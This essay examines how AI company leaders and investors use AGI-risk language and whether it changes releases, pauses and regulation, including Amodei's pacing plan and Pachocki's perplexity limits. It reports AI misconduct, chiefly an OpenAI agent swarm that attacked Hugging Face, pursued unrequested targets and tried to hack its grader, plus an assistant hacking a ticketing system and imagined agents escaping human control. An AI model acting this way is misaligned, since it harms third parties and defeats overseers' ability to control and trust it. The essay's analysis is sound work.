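# How technology executives and investors talk about AGI risk, and whether it changes what their companies do

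## The risk vocabulary and where company decisions are made

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build it. Their leaders say publicly that it could go badly wrong, and some say it could cause human extinction. The terms they use for this danger come from a small community of philosophers and computer scientists who worked on the problem long before any company had a prospect of building AGI. To judge whether these terms now affect what the companies do, one has to know what the terms mean and who makes decisions inside a company.

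### What the words mean

Companies define AGI at different levels of capability. Google (2025) described it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. In the same month, Google DeepMind's plan for the technology, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), addressed a more capable system, one that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. An executive who says AGI is close may mean either, and the two could arrive years apart.

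Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A system is misaligned when it pursues aims, or acts in ways, that they did not intend. Google DeepMind (2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks into the ticketing system to get seats that other people already hold. The customer gets the seats, but never thought to rule out taking other people's bookings, because a human assistant would not need to be told. Shah and colleagues define misalignment more narrowly, as a system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent, though they use "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias that the model learned in training.

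People disagree about whose intentions count. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists goals, interests, preferences and values as candidate targets, and points out that these can differ. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey of the technical literature, found no consensus on a definition of alignment. Because the term is loosely defined, a company can truthfully report progress on alignment when it has made a chatbot more obliging to its customers.

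An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Company rules mostly cover smaller disasters. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to the original idea, because Anthropic counts existential threats among the "catastrophic risks" that the policy covers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concerns "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The threshold in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. One defensible reason for these lower thresholds is that companies can test whether a model helps a novice make a known pathogen, but nobody can test a model for its tendency to cause human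 extinction. Still, when an executive speaks of extinction and then points to the company's safety rules, those rules are about something else, or at best about a much wider class of events.

The last term is recursive self-improvement, which means AI systems doing the work that produces more capable AI systems. Shah and colleagues describe a loop in which automated research yields more AI systems, and more efficient ones, which then automate more research. OpenAI and Anthropic have each tried to define when this would have begun in earnest. OpenAI's threshold is either a superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generational improvement in a model in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is either models that could replace its whole research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or AI progress at double its earlier pace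 for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Both companies worry that new dangers could then appear faster than people can notice and deal with them.

### Where the words came from

Worry about AI risk is older than the companies and most of the vocabulary now used to discuss it. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, traces it from the fiction of Samuel Butler in 1863 to the computer scientists Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. Wiener thought the difficulty was making sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one people have. The mathematician I. J. Good added the idea of rapid self-improvement in 1966.

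Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher outside the universities, was writing about "friendly AI" by 2004. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in 2014, and *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) sets out its two premises. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, so a very intelligent system may not be benevolent. The instrumental convergence thesis is that a system with almost any goal will find it useful to preserve itself, improve itself and acquire resources, even at people's expense. Bostrom concluded that a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond human performance in virtually every domain) poses an existential risk if its objectives do not match ours. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, defended a version of the second premise, which gave the argument support from within mainstream computer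 science. Yudkowsky came to a bleaker view. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), he holds that any superintelligence derived from current methods will escape control and cause human extinction. The same paper stresses the influence of effective altruism, a movement that treats reducing existential risk as a long-term moral priority.

The early laboratories kept using the risk vocabulary but changed what it meant. At OpenAI, alignment came to mean a set of training techniques, chiefly reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. *Safety without alignment* (2023) argues that the popularity of such techniques led people in technology circles to confuse alignment with safety. Paul Christiano, who did foundational work on the method, led alignment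 research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He later founded a nonprofit for alignment research, and the OpenAI Foundation has since appointed him to its board. Executives now also commonly use Bostrom's term "superintelligence". For example, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called on 30 November 2026 for limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, as reported in RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*.

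### Three meanings of "safety"

An executive who promises safety may mean preventing loss of control, preventing misuse or ensuring ordinary product quality. Preventing loss of control means that people can still direct, modify or shut down a model. Preventing misuse means stopping people from doing harm with a model that works as designed, as when a hacker uses one to attack a power grid. Product quality means that a service answers correctly and does not leak its customers' data.

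The division roughly follows one that Shah and colleagues draw by adversary, which is the AI system in misalignment, the user in misuse, and nobody in mistakes. They leave mistakes out of their plan because they think standard engineering practice, such as testing, already handles them well. They also leave out structural risks, which are harms that arise among many people, organisations and AI systems and that no single party could have prevented by behaving differently. A commercial race between developers is an obvious candidate. Technical work that omits these risks does not address the whole danger, even if a company presents it that way.

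Money spent on one of these aims may not help another, and may even set it back. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. An AI that reliably does what its user wants will do so for a terrorist too, unless something else stops it. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle, so the tradeoff may not be permanent.

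The companies mix these meanings in their public writing. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, analysed 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They found bioweapons, biased outputs, deceptive models and rules for users' conduct discussed together, along with an assurance to enterprise customers that OpenAI does not train on their data by default. The companies readily discussed responsibility, which they divided among themselves, users and governments, but they were vague about who would face consequences when a model did harm. The study is interpretive, and its documents came from the top search results for words such as "trust" and "harm", so it is good evidence of how these companies write but does not show how they behave.

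From the other side, *Views on AI aren't binary* objects to reserving "safety" for extinction risk, because a person who suffers discrimination from an AI system in law enforcement has a safety problem too. The point is fair, and it is a reason to ask executives which kind of safety their company is paying for rather than limit the word to one camp's meaning.

### Who decides, and what

Under OpenAI's published *Preparedness Framework*, an internal panel called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the tests on a model and recommends whether to release it. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The same leadership appoints the panel's members for one-year terms and can decide without them. OpenAI states that the panel has no power to "filibuster". The board, which has a Safety and Security Committee, can reverse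 a decision.

OpenAI (2025) dated that committee to May 2024. De and colleagues record that Altman was among its first members, so the chief executive initially sat on the body meant to oversee him. Zico Kolter now chairs it, with Christiano as a colleague. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, but the same two bodies appear in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which it published in November. There, the company states that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. On paper, safety staff advise, the chief executive decides, and directors can overrule the decision if they learn of it in time and are willing to.

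GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic needs prior approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust if it justifies proceeding partly on the grounds that its model adds little to the risk other developers already create. The company set up the trust to help it keep to its public mission. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also committed the company to maintaining a Responsible Scaling Officer. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes two internal councils. The chief operating officer co-chairs one, which reviews projects against the company's principles and advises the teams. Shane Legg, a co-founder, leads the other, which focuses on AGI.

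Research leads can decide, less formally, which experiments may run in a given week. In August 2026, after OpenAI had tightened its requirements, its vice president of research and safety, Amelia Glaese, told reporters that people could not proceed with their work until their training runs met the new standard, however long that took (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). OpenAI's legal department also has a role, determining which changes the company's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires.

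Investors and large customers are not part of these procedures, but they influence companies by supplying or withholding money. Microsoft has invested $13.8 billion in OpenAI and owns 27 per cent of its stock, according to Fortune (2026). Large corporate customers have no vote, but the assurance about training data is the sort of promise they ask for before signing a contract.

The decisions that matter are what to train, how much to spend on safety, when to release a model, when to stop, and what laws to support. Companies have written most about release. OpenAI, for instance, requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model with "High" capability, such as one that gives novices meaningful help toward making a known biological weapon. Decisions about training come earlier and outsiders see less of them, but OpenAI has disclosed its decision to train its frontier models (its most capable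 ones) without live internet access. On spending, the *Preparedness Framework* makes OpenAI's chief executive responsible for resourcing the safeguards.

The companies' written commitments differ most on stopping development. OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the higher "Critical" level, for which no adequate safeguards yet exist. Anthropic declines to commit unconditionally to the measures it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. As for laws, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) sets out OpenAI's preferred federal regime, while De and colleagues quote Anthropic asking for "surgical" regulation and Google urging governments to be cautious about liability.

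### Four degrees of reaching a decision

A public warning can end up close to these decisions or nowhere near them. It helps to grade the distance.

1. The word appears in a document. A company writes that AI might deceive its makers or escape their control. This costs almost nothing, and much of what De and colleagues collected belongs here.
2. The company writes a rule, which links a stated danger to a required action. OpenAI's promise to halt at the "Critical" level is one. Rules have exits, though. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them, on condition that it announces the change, judges that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival. And the company that wrote a rule can rewrite it, as Anthropic did when it gave up its earlier commitment to reach acceptable risk levels whatever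 its competitors did.
3. Money or staff move. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was devoting more computing power to understanding how its systems reason and act. An increase of this kind means little until one knows what it started from and how fast the rest of the budget was growing.
4. The company delays or drops a profitable action. By its own account in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI has paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. How much such a step proves depends on what the company gave up, since holding back a product that customers would have rejected anyway is cheap.

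A company does not have to take these steps in order. It can withhold a model when no rule requires it to, or write a strict rule for a case that never arises.

### Talk before a decision and talk as its cause

Suppose a chief executive warns of dangerous models in the spring and the company postpones releasing one in the autumn. The delay could have several explanations. The warning may have constrained the company, because staff and the public would have noticed if it acted inconsistently. Or the executive may have sincerely feared the technology and both issued the warning and delayed the model for that reason, in which case the warning is evidence of the fear but did not cause the delay. An accident or a new law may also have caused it. Or the model may simply not have been ready, and the company cited the old warning as a more respectable reason for a delay that engineering problems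 had already made inevitable.

OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 shows how hard it is to separate the influence of risk vocabulary from that of events. In July an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August OpenAI disclosed that it had paused part of its training for two weeks and was keeping on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company said the new measures were not solely a response to the breach. It had also concluded that another model, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattack capability, and much of the document containing those thresholds dated from 2023. The vocabulary therefore plausibly had some effect, because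 it gave OpenAI a threshold, set years earlier, against which to judge Astra. But OpenAI also says it significantly restructured the systems that contain its models after the incident. If the written warnings had been enough on their own, one would expect that work to have come before the breach.

Better evidence of causation would be a rule, written before the event, that specifies the trigger and requires the action the company then took. So would internal papers in which decision-makers cite that rule as their reason. It would also help to compare the company with a rival that faced the same incident and market but had issued no such warnings. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, so a company that follows such a document may be acting on its convictions or complying with the law.

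## How technology executives took up the language of AI risk

Elon Musk and Sam Altman warned that AI could cause catastrophe before either had an AI model to sell. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has compiled company leaders' statements about extreme risks. The earliest is from 2014, when Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" and asked for regulatory oversight. A similar collection by the journalist Garrison Lovely includes a blog post from February 2015, almost a year before OpenAI's founding, in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he said AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, though there would be "great companies" in the meantime.

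Mark Zuckerberg, whose company was then called Facebook, thought such talk made little sense and invited Musk to dinner to change his mind. Lovely excerpts the account from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. Zuckerberg and his colleagues, among them the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argued that Nick Bostrom's philosophy had nothing to do with the software in any laboratory. They said DeepMind's programs could score points in Pong and Space Invaders but were useless for anything else, and that anyone could switch them off. Musk replied that AI was improving so quickly that it might turn from harmless to dangerous before anyone realised. The two sides largely agreed about existing programs but disagreed about whether people would get any warning before AI became dangerous, and executives still argue about that.

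In 2016 Zuckerberg called the fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and said that nobody would have built an aeroplane if people had put safety first. Other leaders of large companies mostly took his side. In 2018 Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped".

Early in 2023, after ChatGPT became famous, interviewers began asking technology executives about the risks of AI. Altman described his worst case as "lights out for all of us". Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, agreed that runaway AI would be "a real problem" and proposed starting with uses in which people are unquestionably in charge. Sundar Pichai of Google told CBS that the downside was that humanity "loses control of the technology it's developing". The CBS voice-over explained this as losing control over disinformation and fake images, though Pichai may have meant something much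 larger.

### The extinction statement of 2023

That year Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, but many technology leaders disagreed with it at the time, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Several heads of AI companies signed the statement, which did not call for a pause or any particular law. The Future of Life Institute lists the statement's signatories at each company and describes how the company and its leaders had talked about extreme risks up to November 2025.

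| Company | Signatories of the 2023 statement | How the company and its leaders talk, according to the Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei (chief executive), Daniela Amodei (president), Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah (co-founders) | Both raise extreme risks regularly and unprompted |
| OpenAI | Altman, Adam D'Angelo (board member), Wojciech Zaremba (co-founder) | Both do so sometimes; Altman has become more optimistic |
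| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis (chief executive), Shane Legg (co-founder), Lila Ibrahim (chief operating officer) | The laboratory's leaders do so regularly, company documents rarely, Google's leaders not at all |
| xAI | Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu (co-founders) | The company does not; Musk has a long record of warnings |
| Meta | None listed | Rarely; its leaders offer the strongest counter-argument |
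| DeepSeek | None listed | Researchers and policy staff have begun to, after earlier silence |
| Z.ai | None listed | Company documents rarely do; its leaders are increasingly active |
| Alibaba Cloud | None listed | Rarely |

The institute itself takes part in this debate. It published the pause letter that Musk signed. Z.ai's chief executive signed another of its statements, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the institute counts that signature as evidence of the company's engagement. Its entries carry dates and links, so anyone can check them. But a list of striking quotations, whether the institute's or Lovely's, doesn't show how often an executive spoke this way or what the same person told customers around the same time.

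The signatories had also endorsed a warning of "extinction" without agreeing on how it might come about. In October 2023 Amodei put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. His figure covered a model going wrong by itself, people or states misusing one, AI provoking conflict, and society failing to cope, so it does not estimate the danger from misalignment alone. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was mainly concerned about misuse. He called AI an "existential risk" that same year and defined the term as a great many people being harmed or killed, which could fall far short of extinction.

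### A softer tone in 2024 and 2025

Altman began to sound less worried within months of signing. Shortly before OpenAI's board briefly removed him in November 2023, he said that he did not think "we're all going to go extinct" and that the world was heading for its best period ever. In his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age", the only risk he named was change in employment. That December he predicted that AGI would arrive sooner than most people expect and "matter much less", and said the safety concerns belonged to a later stage, superintelligence. In 2025 he wrote that living through the transition would feel "impressive but manageable".

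Amodei changed his emphasis too. In October 2024 he published "Machines of Loving Grace", a 14,000-word essay on how well things could go with AI, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". When an interviewer asked him the next month for his probability of doom, he said he had never liked the phrase. He wanted ways of measuring risk that would disturb economic progress as little as possible, and added that "the last thing we wanna do is slow down".

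Lovely connects Altman's change in rhetoric with OpenAI getting closer to profitability and Altman getting closer to power. The timing fits, but it also fits a less suspicious explanation, that Altman became less worried after hundreds of millions of people had used chatbots for two years without disaster. Altman himself gave a similar reason when he wrote that society is resilient and adapts quickly, but the quotations are not enough to show which explanation is right.

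Not everyone softened their language. In 2025 Amodei still spoke of AI autonomy that could threaten millions of lives, and Hassabis compared AI to nuclear energy and called deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous". But Pichai, whose company owns Hassabis's laboratory, said at a summit in Paris that the biggest risk "could be missing out". In November 2025 OpenAI took a graver tone than Altman had, calling the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic" and raising the possibility that the whole field should slow down as it neared recursive self-improvement. This was eight months before one of its models broke into Hugging Face, so the alarm of 2026 did not begin with that incident.

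### What companies published in those years

OpenAI used the word "safety" and its variants more often in 2024, the year of Altman's cheerful essay, than in any other year up to mid-2025. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026), the source of this finding, covers 424 articles from OpenAI's website and 30 of its research publications, all published between December 2015 and July 2025. The researchers reduced words to their root forms, sorted related words into 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safely" and "safety" count together, and counted each concept's mentions by year. They also used software to group recurring phrases by meaning, which can reveal themes that nobody thought to look for, and read by hand the articles that used a form of "ethic" or carried a safety label.

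On OpenAI's website, "safe" and "safety" reached 687 mentions in 2024 and "risk" reached 386. "Alignment" hardly appeared until 2019 but rose to 57 mentions by 2022. "Ethics" never appeared more than seven times in a year. Only 16 of the 424 articles (3.8 per cent) contained any form of the word, and 11 of those used it once. The article that used it most announced a new compliance officer, whose previous job at Uber had "ethics" in its title. The word was more common in OpenAI's research publications. Of the 180 that Wilfley and colleagues reviewed, 31 (17.2 per cent) used a form of it, and two of the three that used it most had outside co-authors.

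Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety and alignment, which they call ethics-washing. The counts are better evidence of the absorption than of ethics-washing. They are totals rather than rates, so a company that publishes twice as much will appear to care twice as much. The 30 publications among the 454 documents were included because they contain a form of "ethic", so the collection can't be used to calculate an overall rate. A writer can also discuss fairness or harm to workers at length without using the word "ethics".

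Counting words also doesn't separate their different senses. "Policy" appeared 143 times on the website in 2017 and 2018, when OpenAI said little about government. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which a program chooses its next action, and Wilfley and colleagues caught this technical sense by looking at the surrounding phrases. The same check shows that some of the later growth in "safety" comes from organisational phrases, including the name of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Because the sample contains only one company, it can't show whether OpenAI was following its industry, leading it or departing from it. Wilfley and colleagues ask for comparisons with other firms and with what companies do in practice.

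De and colleagues interpreted their 75 company documents instead of counting words. Two of the researchers developed a coding scheme on samples, and one then applied it to all the documents. They left out Microsoft because its documents mostly addressed business customers.

De and colleagues found that the companies use the danger of AI to establish their authority. OpenAI wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AGI's effects on society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. A warning about the technology thus becomes a reason to build it. The companies also described safety as a process that never finishes. OpenAI defended gradual release by saying there is "a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and Anthropic compared its evaluations to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests of new aircraft. De and colleagues think that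 stressing unpredictability in this way gives companies room to fail. It does, although no laboratory can foresee everything a hundred million users will try. Their method shows that these arguments occur in the documents, but not how common they are.

### Amodei's call for a slower pace

At the start of 2026, Amodei published a 38-page essay, "The Adolescence of Technology". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the essay warned of "real danger" that superhuman intelligence would do civilisation-level damage without quick and intelligent intervention. Later that year, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who needs a full day to say hello.

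By September some of OpenAI's leaders were saying similar things. In "An Alien Mind", published on 6 September, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) also quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who imagined AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks beyond human control.

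Six days after Pachocki's essay, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and that the pace could exceed people's ability to understand and control them. His second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The attack did little harm, but Amodei argued that a more capable swarm with the same degree of misalignment could have been catastrophic. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

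His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order.

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments, examine its training processes and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, and Amodei wanted government support for it.
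3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Pacing in this sense allows training to continue, but companies must take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders must confirm that they have.

Amodei had to explain why he was now asking for a delay that he had resisted earlier. He argued that when people proposed a pause in 2023, nobody could have said what to do with the extra time, because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying alignment on them would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thought researchers could learn much more from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. This is a good reply to the charge that he simply changed sides, since the value of a delay depends on what researchers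 can do with it. But it does not fully explain why, in November 2024, he argued against slowing down on the grounds that it would interrupt economic progress.

### The replies

Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. A day later he disagreed with Amodei about the law, writing that companies did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin providing this confidence. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis thought the direction was right but the details were unfinished, and pointed to his own proposal for an industry standards body that would develop tests and work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories.

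The endorsers had commercial relations with one another. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's for data-centre capacity. Musk's agreement may still be sincere, since he had been saying such things for twelve years. But his three words on X commit him to very little, and Amodei's essay contains at least three proposals he could have been agreeing with. The endorsements are most specific about evaluators and vaguest about who would set a limit and at what level.

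Critics concentrated on that second question. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's premise that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the plan a cartel that would bend competition rules to dictate terms to everyone else. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the company attacked in July, did not think a few laboratories could solve safety in private, and asked for his company to join Anthropic's evaluator programme.

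Anthropic's market position does not show what Amodei wanted, because a slowdown that froze the market would protect the leader's position but also make the leader give up the most growth.

David Sacks, a venture investor and frequent critic of Amodei, asked why companies needed government at all, since the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. Amodei's essay contains a partial answer, which is that a company that abstains may leave the technology to authoritarian powers. A few days earlier, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same fear, saying that America could not pause because "the Chinese won't pause". Amodei's third step is meant to answer this objection, though he concedes that it may be much harder to achieve than the first.

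### A proposed limit, and a warning from Meta

Amodei's second step called for limits without giving a unit in which to measure them. On 22 November Pachocki suggested one. He proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). One takes the probability p that it gave to the token that actually followed, and averages the penalty −ln p over a long text of N tokens:

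log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | preceding tokens)

Perplexity is e raised to this power. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values mean better prediction.

OpenAI published its own measurements, made on parts of its internal code that it had kept out of training. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, began to resolve open mathematics problems. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between roughly 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity would fall from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2 in that range.

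Under his "common limits", developers would agree on a first value that none of them may cross and a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Once they reached the milestone, they could move to the next limit. His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software inspect the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reported that he thought the matter was urgent because AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027.

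Pachocki listed several weaknesses. Developers use different test data, perplexity does not translate directly into success at any task, and extended reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total penalty of 100. One divides the passage into 125 tokens and averages 0.80 per token, while the other divides it into 143 and averages 0.70. The second appears to be at the edge of Pachocki's window although it is no better. Developers could avoid this by averaging over characters instead of tokens. The gap between perplexity and ability is harder to correct for, and Pachocki seems to allow for that with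 the phrase "perplexity and other measurements".

Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, and on 30 November he called for limits on superintelligence itself. The Vanguard USA found no report of any other developer agreeing to the common limits. OpenAI did accept a small disadvantage by proposing them, since competitors can see from the figures where it stands.

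Also on 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or over a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. Two days earlier, the mathematician Levent Alpoge had claimed that, with help from Anthropic's Claude, he had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Wang took this as a sign that the scientific problems of making AI more capable were probably solved. He accused the industry of "lazy thinking" for treating superintelligence as inevitable, and urged companies to leave what he called the default path.

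*'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*, in The Free Press Journal, notes that Wang does not say whether Meta is on that path. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, reports that Wang told a commentator Meta was investing more in safety every day and had "rigorous processes". He gave no figure for that investment. The same Sunday, Musk, who had agreed with Amodei in September, told his followers that SpaceX would be "using a lot of SI" (superintelligence) in future.

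### Executives who reject the warnings or redirect them

Wang's employer, Meta, had spent a decade arguing the other side. LeCun, as Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the most technical version of its case. In 2024 he called worries about existential risk "complete B.S." and wanted to see the beginning of a design for something smarter than a house cat before anyone worried about superintelligence. His objection depends on his estimate of what AI systems can do, and Wang now holds nearly the opposite estimate. Someone who accepts Wang's estimate could still doubt that a system able to prove theorems will have goals, but that would be a different argument from LeCun's.

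Zuckerberg objects to talk of doom even though he expects AI to become very powerful. In 2024 he said he worried more about an untrustworthy government or company having very strong AI than about the AI itself. In an August 2026 essay he called superintelligence one of the most important technologies in history and found it "surprising" that its developers' talk was so "filled with doom". He could not see why anyone who believed that AI would make most of humanity irrelevant would rush to build it. The question is fair, and Amodei answers that abstaining leaves others to build it. Zuckerberg proposes giving superintelligence to everyone so that no one holds too much power. This helps against a tyrant but does nothing obvious about a system that no owner controls. Zuckerberg seems to see some of this problem, since according to Wang he has asked all laboratories to devote most of their computing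 power to serving people rather than to recursive self-improvement.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips on which AI companies train their models, questions the motives of people who warn about AI risk. In 2023 he told a reporter that AI worked no differently from a microwave oven and that he had never worried about it. By September 2026 he was talking openly about the arrival of AGI, so he is unlikely to think the systems trivial. He suggested that laboratories stressed security dangers because they were about to sell security products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. Huang also gains from the view he defends, since Nvidia sells more chips when laboratories train faster and agreed that month to buy Hugging Face, though having an interest in a view does not make it wrong.

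Nadella has moved further than Huang, though he doesn't talk about extinction. In June 2023 he said he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast", because he was thinking of the parts of the world that the industrial revolution reached late. In September 2026 he backed independent auditors and wanted mechanisms "to make this more than just talk". Most of his reply, though, was about customers losing control to a supplier, rather than the loss of control to machines that Amodei writes about. He said that open and closed models should both thrive and that no handful of companies should control the field. He also wanted each firm to be able to build its knowledge into models it owns, and Microsoft sells to such firms.

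Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly accepted the danger but was untroubled by it. He is said to have privately dismissed efforts to prevent extinction as "speciesist" and regarded superintelligence as the next step in evolution. Lovely attributes this to several independent sources, and Page has not said it publicly.

### How the meaning of "alignment" shifts

Executives use "alignment" as loosely as "control". Sometimes they mean something that human survival depends on. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans and that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Pachocki's statement that no laboratory has solved alignment and Amodei's fear of a more capable swarm reflect the same meaning. In this sense, alignment is either solved or unsolved, and a partial solution may achieve little.

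Elsewhere, alignment is a quality that a product can have more or less of. De and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that it spent more than six months making GPT-4 "safer and more aligned" before releasing it. That may well be true, but GPT-4 could be more aligned than its predecessor without any progress on the problem that worries Hubinger. Google used the example of a robot barista that is told to deliver coffee as quickly as possible and throws the cup. Anyone would notice that failure at once and an engineer would quickly correct it, whereas Hubinger's problem concerns systems that may be too capable for anyone to correct afterwards.

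The third use is competitive. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted to show that a company can build carefully and "succeed commercially", and to make safety "something on which AI companies compete". He counts alignment work as part of safety, and he presents his pacing plan as a further step in this "race to the top". In the same essay he describes misalignment as a potential catastrophe for everyone. Both can be true, just as an airline can advertise its safety record and also fear crashes. But customers reward the alignment they can see, such as a model that follows instructions and does not embarrass them. They have much less reason to pay for research on a loss of control that has not happened, so competition will not supply that research unless somebody else pays for it.

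Altman's second reply to Amodei asked for "shared standards for misalignment, monitoring, and safety". A company that means this would have to give up some of the commercial advantage it gets from alignment, because its competitors would benefit too. Pachocki's published perplexity figures are a modest example. Giving rivals an alignment technique that the company's own customers were paying for would be a larger sacrifice.

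## What venture investors say about AI risk and what power they hold

OpenAI and Anthropic have funded much of their work with outside money, some of it from venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies and expect a few big successes to pay for many failures. A fund can lose no more than it put in, but a success may return that amount many times over. If one of its companies caused a catastrophe, nearly all of the harm would fall on other people. These incentives give venture investors less reason than the public to worry about extreme risks. Some do worry less, but others have been among the most worried people in the industry.

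### The range of opinion in 2023

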